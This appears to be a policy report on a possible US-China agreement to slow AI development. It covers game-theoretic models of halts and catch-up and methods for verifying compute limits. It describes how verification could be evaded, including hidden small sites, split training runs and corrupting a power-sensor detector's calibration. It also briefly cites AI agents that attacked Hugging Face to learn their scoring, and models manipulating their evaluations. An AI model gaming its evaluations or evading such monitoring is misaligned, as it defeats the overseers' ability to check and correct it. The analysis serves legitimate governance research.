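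An unequal deal would give the follower more reason to cheat than the leader. If an agreement preserved the leader's advantage and gave it 70% of the gains, the leader would prefer to race alone only if *p* were below 26%, while the follower would prefer to if *p* were below 68%. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that makes it permanently second, and want the US to push for a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. The more of its lead the US wanted to keep, the bigger the threat it would need. In the game, with *p* at 20%, the threatened penalty would have to reduce the follower's payoff by about 0.25 to stop it from cheating on an equal deal, and by about 0.44 on the 70–30 deal.

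### Which game is realistic

Economists who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma often assume that governments care mainly about relative power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus its rival's, with a weight for the intensity of the rivalry. Safety work slows capability, so a state that does more of it alone becomes less secure, and both states do too little. The formula leaves out catastrophe because, the paper argues, defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a later one. The formula would therefore not fit a government that expected to lose control soon.

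*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include catastrophe and is even more pessimistic. It compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits can expect to survive. A first strike is worthwhile there only if the prize exceeds

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the upfront cost. If *π* is 0.5 and *I* is 1, raising *D* from 10 to 20 raises the required prize from 12 to 22. Fear of retaliation therefore deters an attack. In the paper's AI race, a state that waits is no safer, because its rival's system could cause the same catastrophe. The damage affects racing and waiting equally, so it drops out of the decision however large it is.

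This result holds only if the rival is just as dangerous whether or not the other state holds back. If the rival gets many of its methods from the leader, the leader reduces the danger by waiting.

Other researchers think restraint could be in a state's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates how harmful racing must be before a state does better by pausing. It builds on earlier work that treats the race as a trust dilemma, because racing makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the gains from winning may be smaller than they appear and that one state's racing encourages others to race. How much a state stands to gain matters a lot. If a state that raced alone won 60% of the gains instead of 90%, it would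 be tempted to race only when the risk was below 21%.

A government that doubted AI could become very powerful would probably see less risk in it and less to gain from it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* claims that Chinese leaders don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence, since otherwise they would worry more about being one or two years behind. This is only an inference from their behaviour. If it is true, they would be more willing to race because they see little risk, but would feel less urgency because they see little to gain, and it isn't obvious which would matter more.

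### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The simple game leaves out time, but real governments could stop, watch each other and start again if one of them cheated. Gan (2026) models this in *Agreements Have a Clock*, with a follower that starts six months behind the leader.

Both countries move along a scale of capability from 0, where AI systems automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1. Compute doubles every six months, but doubling the speed of research takes four times as much research compute, so research speed doubles only once a year.

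The follower's monthly progress has two sources:

progress = *a* + *δG*

Here *a* is its own research, *G* is the capability gap between the countries, and *δ* is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is the spread of methods and capabilities from the leader to those behind it, through publication, staff moves, copying or theft. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives some examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies released their own.

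In Gan's model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks, and there is less and less left to copy. In a simplified version where *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

months, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts.

Suppose the follower is 29.4 units behind, and at first gains 1 unit a month from its own research and 3.9 from diffusion. Diffusion weakens as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at its initial speed. After six months it still has about 9 units to go, and by the end it relies almost entirely on its own research.

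The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. Gan took it and the size of the lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. In the simplified version of the model, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time would require diffusion to provide 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead would require 58%.

Estimates of the real lag vary. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put China three to six months behind. The gap was that small, despite the US having about five times as much compute, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, later put the possible gap at up to nine months. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a commentary on the renewed American lead, notes that the best Chinese model ranks only twelfth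 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, down from fourth before the firm introduced harder tests in October. Negotiators would have trouble agreeing on the lag if new tests can change a model's ranking that much.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead longer than one that stops. It has to at least match the pace of the follower's own research, which in Gan's model is about 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader could do this with less than 1% of its compute, compared with the 50% it uses for research at full speed. But its lead would shrink to almost nothing, and it would have no time to react if the follower sped up.

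### Why time runs out on an agreement

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to halt capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The main danger is a breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a country that had agreed to restraint. The response window is the time the other country has to act before it is too late. If the follower breaks out, Gan counts the time from the start of its secret advance until it reaches the leader's frozen level, then subtracts any time the leader needs to restart.

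The window is 12 months when the halt begins, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It shrinks even though the capability gap hasn't changed, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret programme that starts later can therefore move faster. Officials who watched only the gap would miss that the agreement had become less secure.

Gan models when cooperation fails by giving each country a value of 1 for survival and another 4 for full strategic control. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both halt, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After subtracting costs, a country gets 2.5 if both halt, 3.2 if it successfully breaks out while its rival halts, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

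Monitoring makes a breakout risky, because if inspectors discover it in time, the other country restarts and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32% chance of timely discovery lowers the expected value of cheating to 2.5, the same as complying. Inspectors would still fail to discover 68% of breakouts in time, but a government that accepted these numbers would have no reason to attempt one. A more cautious government might insist on a higher detection rate and pay more for it.

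When the window is shorter, inspectors have to work faster to reach the same 32%, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the halt | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Most each country would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
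| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9 of the halt, when the window is 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would accept the cost. The date depends heavily on the terms of the agreement and the position of the two countries.

| Case | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
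| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Cooperation never starts |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the mutual halt safer. In Gan's example, it cuts the risk from 10% to 6.8%, so each country has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring. The game stops applying at 31.8 months, the figure for cheap monitoring, because less time then remains in the 36-month halt than a breakout would need. The leader would restart on schedule before the follower could pass it.

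The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year halt. In Gan's base case, cooperation would fail less than a third of the way through. Growing compute shortens the window, so one remedy would be for the agreement to limit the total number of chips as well as what developers do with them. Gan treats the growth of compute as given and does not work out how much such a limit would help.

### Rivals with equal compute

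In the base case, which has a clear leader, the follower catches up in 12 months. A follower that is still six months behind, but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, doesn't slow down as it gets closer and catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which costs more than either country would pay. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could start an agreement, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

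Countries with equal capability have an even harder problem, because a country that breaks the agreement is ahead at once. If any lead, however small, were decisive, no amount of monitoring would be enough. Cooperation could last until month 12.4 if a cheater needed 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but it would never start if the cheater needed only six months.

An agreement of this kind is therefore easiest when one country is well ahead, but the country that is behind has the least reason to accept a deal that keeps it there. The leader could compensate it with a larger share of the benefits. In Gan's game, giving the follower 55% of control in a contested race, instead of half, extends cooperation to month 25.7. But negotiators can't hand out control in a race, and a follower would want to know what the leader was giving up in practice.

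### How one country's slowdown can raise the risk

Gan also looks at what happens if only the leader slows down, using two measures that resemble proposals from Lifland and colleagues. Considering the leader alone, a ceiling on its monthly risk cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a rule that makes its researchers use older models cuts it to 68%. With a follower racing at full speed, though, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the rule on older models raises it to 87%.

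Global risk rises because both rules slow the leader most near the end of the scale, when its systems are already very dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, so the world has two sets of dangerous systems for longer.

Other ways of slowing down lower the risk. If the leader halts alone for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety research, the global risk falls to 29%. If it uses that compute to serve customers instead, the risk falls only to 71%, so the safety research matters more than the halt. Using 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety research throughout lowers the risk to 41%.

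A 12-month mutual halt leaves the risk at 27%, hardly better than when the leader halts alone. The advantage of an agreement is that the halt can last longer without the follower overtaking the leader. A 24-month mutual halt lowers the risk to 7%, and a 36-month one lowers it to 2.3%.

All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop the other country's. If the follower carries on, the risk is 99% in a race, 94% if the leader halts for 12 months and 79% even if both countries halt for 24 months. The risk ceiling and the rule on older models no longer raise the total, since it is already close to 100%. The finding that a slowdown can backfire therefore depends on the assumption that the winner can make the world safe.

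### The assumptions behind the model

Several other assumptions have a large effect on Gan's results:

- **The risk of a race.** The 75% risk and the 18 months at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and are judgements. Doubling the 18 months barely changes how long cooperation lasts, but it raises the risk after a 36-month mutual halt from 2.3% to 10.3%.
- **What governments value.** Gan chose the values for survival and control, and says no evidence guides them. The game also uses lower risks than the rest of the model. With the model's own risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would do better to stay halted even after discovering a breakout. The follower would know this, so the prospect of a restart would not deter it.
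- **What counts as losing.** The leader loses as soon as the follower passes its frozen level. Yet in the same model, a follower that cheated from the first day and met no response for 36 months would still not finish first. The leader would restart on schedule with far more compute and reach the top of the scale at month 39.6. The clock matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a country could use it in a war.
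- **Cheating by the leader.** Gan fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of secret full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.
- **Perfect findings.** Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and monitoring costs only money. In practice it could also reveal secrets, which might put governments off more than the expense.
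- **Willingness to cooperate.** The model shows when an agreement could hold. Both countries racing remains a stable outcome throughout.

The model omits some factors that would help an agreement. For example, governments that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating once. The model's exact figures in months are much less reliable than the general point that a halt becomes harder to enforce while compute keeps growing.

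### Whether to slow the race or only make it safer

Some sceptics accept that AI is dangerous but think a slowdown is unrealistic. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du say the two countries are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Washington fears slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears falling further behind. Zhang and Du recommend narrow cooperation on safety, which would not require the US to trust China, share its best models or slow its own development. Both countries would benefit from containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains.

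This case is strong within its limits, because both governments already have a reason to contain an attack that could reach their own networks. But Zhang and Du acknowledge that even narrow cooperation poses a dilemma, because a company that reports a failure helps everyone but bears the burden itself and may show attackers a weakness. The two governments would need to make reporting worthwhile for companies, or at least protect those that do it.

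Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the prisoner's dilemma isn't permanent. A serious incident could persuade both governments that the risk is above the threshold, and mutual restraint would then be stable if they could reach it. Narrow cooperation also doesn't limit the growth of capabilities, so this year's safeguards may not be enough next year.

Safety cooperation could even make a slowdown harder to agree on. If better safeguards cut the risk of racing alone from 60% to 40% in the simple game, the payoff from racing alone would rise from 0.36 to 0.54, and cheating would become tempting again. That isn't a good reason to reject the safeguards. If they also lowered the risk in a mutual race from 70% to 50%, two states that were racing anyway would each expect 0.25 instead of 0.15. But governments shouldn't assume that safety cooperation will lead to restraint.

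### Whether one country could slow down alone

The usual objection to the US slowing down alone is that China would overtake it. Amodei called this argument "absolutely correct" in a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. Some supporters of a slowdown agree. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) first uses game theory to explain why a unilateral slowdown fails, then discusses ways for the two countries to slow down together.

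Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing US companies would slow China as well. Chinese developers would have weaker American models whose outputs they could train their own models on (distillation), and worse algorithms and models to steal. The essay *America First* similarly expects slower American progress to slow open models elsewhere. If most of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, as in Gan's model, this must be largely true.

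The follower would not necessarily stop if the leader did. It could keep copying what the leader had already built while doing its own research, and in Gan's model together these would let it catch up with a halted leader in a year. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, therefore ask how large the gap would be if the US slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic compute, talent and data, and those that depend on the US through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. Nobody has measured this division well, although it probably matters more to this dispute than the current lag.

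Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different argument for slowing down alone. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which Parrack considers a more important advantage than a research lead of a few months. A leading US company has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks could make its research about 1.9 times as fast. Gan's assumption about research compute gives almost the same figure. A US company could therefore match its rival's research speed with part of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

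Parrack adds that a slowdown might add little delay, because accidents already cause delays. Forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A slower pace would also give US companies time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise end their lead suddenly.

The compute argument is weaker if China can concentrate its resources and the US can't, an objection Parrack also considers. Suppose the largest US developer had a quarter of American compute and China put all of its own into a single project. The US developer's advantage would be 2.25 to one instead of nine to one, so it could slow down much less without losing its lead. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to work for as long as the slowdown lasts.

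A leader could gain more time by reducing diffusion before slowing down. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion extends the 12-month catch-up time by 2.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends it by 1.3 months. Anthropic has argued that acting against both distillation and evasion of chip controls could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. As a US developer, Anthropic would benefit commercially from such measures, but its argument is consistent with Gan's figures.

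According to Qi, US companies are already trying to reduce diffusion, which forces their pursuers to rely more on their own compute, data and training methods. Over a longer period this could backfire, because a follower that replaced the lost diffusion with its own research and kept up its speed would be harder to hold off. In Gan's model, a follower that gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion, instead of 81%, catches a halted leader in 7.6 months, and an agreement with that follower lasts only until month 2.5.

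On this evidence, the US could probably slow down alone for some months without losing its lead, particularly if it also protected its models better. The case for a unilateral slowdown lasting years is much weaker, because a determined follower would keep building its own capacity. A leader that slowed down alone would do best to use the first months to negotiate a mutual halt, while it still had a lead to bargain with.

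## How compliance could be checked and breaches answered

Neither government would keep to a mutual halt for long unless it could tell whether the other was doing the same. How easily it could tell would depend on what they had promised. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues is a useful test case because the act it forbids, training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, is physical and exactly defined.

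*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to check a limit of this kind, assuming that the violator would be a state with plenty of money and skill. It concludes that countries could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice if governments let inspectors in. But most of the technical methods would need years of development.

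| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state declares its chips and data centres | Contradictions with other governments' data | Anything the state leaves out | Total computing power and where it is | Works today |
| Sales and production records | Chips that a buyer received but did not declare | Smuggled chips and untraced older ones | Customers and suppliers | Works today for most chips |
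| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 MW | Small or disguised sites | Locations of large sites | Works today |
| Power records | Large, steady loads | Small sites, or sites with their own generators | Industrial activity | Works today if utilities cooperate |
| Inspectors who count chips | Missing or extra chips at a known site | Unknown sites, and what the chips ran | Layout and physical security | Could start at once |
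| Chips that report their location | Chips that have moved | Older chips, and chips whose keys someone has stolen | Rough location | Needs development |
| Logs, with samples run again | False entries | Work that nobody logged | Code, data and weights, without a trusted site | Needs development |
| Sensors on power or network cables | Activity that differs from the declaration | Some disguised training | Timing and type of work, perhaps its content | Power sensor tested on single chips; network device only proposed |
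| Slow links between groups of chips | Prevents most large runs across groups | Runs inside one group | Very little | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Work that breaks the rules | Flaws in the processor itself | Little, if the design works | Needs development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and research | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Whatever employees know | Works today |

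### Finding the chips

After a state declared its chips, other governments would compare the list with sales records. The comparison should work well for new chips because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

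Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at half speed, they could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour.

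A million chips in one place would be hard to hide because they would draw about a gigawatt. Smaller sites are easier to hide. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones.

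A state doesn't need a large site to break a low limit. The table below assumes H100s at half speed.

| Size of hidden site | Can others find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | Very unlikely | 8 months | 630 years |
| 1,000 chips | Unlikely | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 chips | Usually, unless the state disguises it | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
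| 100,000 chips | Probably, even if the state disguises it | 6 hours | 8 months |

A strict limit on training compute is much harder to verify than a loose one. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, which satellites would make hard to break in secret. But satellites would become less useful over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in less than seven years.

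Even the larger sites in the table may go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Power records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated buildings also draw a steady load. This is a good reason to follow Scher and Thiergart's advice and focus more on tracking chips, which a state has to get from somewhere, than on searching for buildings.

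Inspectors could immediately start counting chips at declared sites and installing cameras to make sure none left. Later, chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 km of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but if someone extracted the key, another device could answer while the chip was somewhere else.

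### Checking what the chips ran

Knowing where the chips are does not show whether anyone used them for a prohibited run. Data centres could log all their work, and inspectors could check that the unexplained chip time was too little for such a run. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would require these logs to be almost complete. Over a year, 100,000 H100s at half speed perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of that, the remaining 0.1% would still exceed the limit. With a limit of 10²⁷, they would need to account for only about 37%.

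Inspectors could test a log by rerunning a sample of the recorded work and comparing the results. They would need the developer's code and data, so Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, though they call such a facility "a tall order".

The chip could also prove a claim without revealing the model, for example that total training compute stayed below the limit. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected mode that could help. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current versions do not support work spread over several chips, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

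Sensors would need less cooperation from the developer. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded about 23 hours of activity. A detector learned to recognize the declared work, which was running a small language model or sitting idle, without seeing any examples of training. In a day of recordings, it then caught all 188 usable episodes of training hidden inside the declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

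The detector's weak point is the recording it learns from. The verifier has to make it on the operator's own chips, so the operator could secretly train a model at the same time. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, and the detector stopped noticing the best-disguised run. It still raised no alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have thought it was working. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with training that closely resembles permitted work.

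Kimpson's result is encouraging, but it falls far short of showing that detection would work in a data centre. The model had only 168 million parameters, and the hidden training was not adapted to evade the detector. The experiment also left out the disguise that worked best against earlier detectors, a form of training that needs little computing, mixed with other work, which had cut detection to 43% in one study. If 10,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 every hour. They might respond only when many chips raised an alarm together, but a cheat could then spread a training run thinly to avoid a response.

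Other devices would monitor network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, so that verifiers could later compare it with the declared work. The design is still schematic, and it would provide evidence of what the cluster ran but not determine whether the agreement allowed it.

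Restricting the network between chips may be simpler than interpreting its traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a finished model's text inputs and outputs, but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access but no access to code. This is probably the most practical hardware method for a high limit, but it isn't enough for the draft treaty's limit, because 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about six months.

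The most ambitious option is a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

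Work on verification has not produced a system that governments can use. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes those working on the technology as a small group of engineers. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-expert's review from December, finds that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. The review concludes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on.

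Governments could verify a very strict halt at known sites today, because an inspector can easily confirm that a building has no power. They can't yet verify a limit on training while the same chips serve millions of customers. A shutdown would cost far more than such a limit, so better tools for verifying limits would make an agreement more attractive as well as easier to check.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simple methods. It argues that if inspectors worked alongside staff and could question them, hiding an unapproved run would be as hard as taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing. That is convincing for declared sites, but a state that wanted to cheat would probably use an undeclared one.

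### What employees know

Interviews and whistleblowers are the main way to learn about an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective, and both can cover almost anything, including chip production, research plans and what a model is for.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a hidden project when more people know about it. If each of 200 employees has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 employees, it is 18%. These figures hold only if employees decide independently, which is doubtful in a country where whistleblowers go to prison and their families might suffer. Governments could offer asylum and money, though this would also attract people with invented stories.

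AI is likely to make interviews less effective. If models do most of the coding and experiments, a secret project needs fewer people, and the state can choose the most loyal ones. A state might eventually need so few staff that interviews would be almost useless.

### What is hardest to verify

A better training method may fit in a few pages and leave no trace that a satellite or power sensor could detect. The draft treaty would mostly rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its restrictions on research. Any better method they missed would also weaken the other checks, because a smaller hidden cluster could then produce the same model.

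A state could divide a training run among several sites, each too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart warn that improvements in distributed training could let groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. The draft treaty's 16-chip rule addresses this in principle. But 16 chips cost about half a million dollars, so the rule covers a great many university departments and small companies, and inspecting them all would be a huge task.

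An agent running on a finished model puts much the same load on a chip when it designs a better training method as when it writes accounting software. Kimpson's detector would flag neither task if the operator had declared that the chip was running a model. To tell them apart, a person or another AI system would have to read the agents' work, including work for private customers.

Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping model weights inside secure data centres and monitoring those sites closely. This cannot work for models whose weights are already public. They also suggest training models to refuse work that violates international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. After the Hugging Face attack, a government would be unwise to rely on such training.

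**Military projects.** A state that lets foreign inspectors into a company's data centre may still refuse them entry to an air base. If the agreement exempted military sites, a government could move its frontier development onto one. A possible compromise is to limit how many chips may enter each military site and let inspectors count them at the gate. The inspectors would not learn what the chips ran, but the cap would limit the site's computing power. This depends on tracking chips well, since the army could also acquire chips that never pass through an inspected gate.

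### How proof of compliance can reveal secrets

Checks that reassure one government can also help it attack or overtake the government being checked. A full list of data centres could be used to pick targets. An inspector who sees how a site protects model weights learns how a spy might steal them. A monitoring device could hide a transmitter or give hackers a way to switch off thousands of chips at once. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement.

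The leader and the follower would want to protect different secrets. The leader would worry most about revealing its training methods, because a follower that learned them could close the gap. The follower might worry more about revealing how far behind it was, or how much it depended on smuggled chips. Each might therefore propose checks that exposed mostly the other's secrets.

Inspectors could reduce the problem by asking narrower questions. They need to know whether a training run stayed below the limit, but not which data it used or how well the model performed. A device that reported only yes or no would reveal very little, but both sides would have to trust it. An American chip monitoring Chinese training could send other information back to the United States, and a Chinese-made device could be built to always report compliance.

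*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Joint work seems sensible even before there is an agreement on pace. Engineers could try to break prototype devices on chips that hold no secrets, and each government could then decide how much to trust the results.

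Until such devices exist, each way of checking has a drawback. Low-technology checks are available now and don't require access to code, but they require inspectors on site. Remote checks are less intrusive, but a capable state can get around them more easily. If a government refuses both, its rival has to rely on trust and its own spies.

### Evaluators inside companies

In his September plan, Amodei asked AI companies to host outside evaluators. McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, points out that none of the plan's three steps would slow development much by itself. The evaluators would be more useful for finding out what a company was doing, because they could read incident reports, attend planning meetings, check whether staff were already using a new model during its waiting period, and see unannounced capabilities.

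Some domestic law already provides for compliance checks. California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law also enables government bodies to check the companies' claims.

A foreign government would learn much less from this. It would have to believe that the evaluators were independent, that the company had shown them everything, and that nobody had removed the important parts of their report. METR's review of Anthropic does not meet the last condition, because the company withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even a perfect report on Anthropic would provide no information about a secret government laboratory in another state.

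A foreign government would also want to know that the evaluators had tested the model the company actually used. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this using the protected mode on some chips. The chip would run only code that both sides had approved, and confirm that the code and weights matched those in use. They caution that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

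Teams of evaluators from different countries could make the reports more believable. But the US government is unlikely to let a Chinese official work inside OpenAI, and the Chinese government would have the same objection to an American at DeepSeek. Both might accept evaluators from a third country, if those evaluators could resist pressure from either government.

Domestic evaluators would still help an international agreement indirectly. A government needs to know what its companies are doing to declare their activities accurately. If independent evaluators also had to sign the declaration, a false one would require more people to take part, and any of them might reveal it.

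### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

Wagman similarly criticizes embedded evaluators for solving the problem inside a laboratory but not between rivals. She proposes negotiating when to brake instead of how fast AI should move. The two governments would agree in advance on signs that a dangerous capability was approaching. If safeguards could not keep up with it, specified development steps would slow or stop before it arrived.

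She suggests five kinds of sign:

- AI systems quickly taking over more of AI research
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- a sharp move towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in computing power
- development practices that leave people less able to see what autonomous systems are doing

The proposal has a practical advantage over a permanent limit on the speed of development, because the parties would only have to agree on what they both want to avoid, not on privacy, censorship or military policy. A government that thinks the danger is far off might also accept it more readily, since it would expect the restrictions not to take effect for a long time.

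Unless the thresholds were high, that government might be surprised to find that the agreement required both countries to slow down on the day it took effect. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic could count as the first sign, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scoring system arguably showed the second. Negotiators who didn't want an immediate slowdown would set the thresholds higher.

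Wagman also accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance is in each side's interest. This standard is more reasonable than certainty, but it still requires the checks above. Of her five signs, only an increase in computing power is often visible from outside. The others appear first in a company's own tests and records, and a government that reported them would be volunteering to slow its own developers.

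The proposal therefore depends on access as much as a compute limit does, and perhaps more. It could begin with the sign that others can see. For example, if an unusually large data centre were being built in one country, the other government might be entitled to ask questions within a week and send inspectors within a month. The parties could add the other signs as they found ways to check them.

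### Answering a suspected breach

An alarm usually justifies an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection. His detector raised an alarm almost constantly when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also reacted to a training run that discarded every change to the model.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating. A check catches 90% of cheats, but also raises a false alarm against 10% of honest states. After one alarm, the chance that the state is cheating is only 32%. A second alarm from an independent check with the same accuracy raises it to 81%, and a third to 97%. The checks have to be independent, because two sensors with the same design flaw could make the same mistake.

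The response to a suspected breach should therefore escalate as the evidence grows. Consultation would come first, perhaps over the incident channel that the US and China agreed to in September, followed by a short-notice inspection. The inspection needs a strict deadline because a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's limit in 23 days, so a state that could delay inspectors for a month might finish the training run before they arrived.

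**Resumed development** is the most believable threat, because the other government can carry it out alone and may want to anyway. It is also the response most likely to destroy the agreement. If the alarm was false, an honest state would see its rival racing and start to race as well. The government could instead resume only part of the work, such as training up to the level that the suspected cheat had reached, and stop again if an inspection found nothing.

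**Loss of chip supply** would leave a country that broke the agreement with its existing chips, which could keep working for years. It would therefore hurt a long secret programme more than a quick breakout. It is also a weaker threat against China than against most other countries, because the US already restricts China's access to advanced chips. If the US relaxed those restrictions as part of a deal, China would have more to lose by breaking it, but would also have more chips to use if it did.

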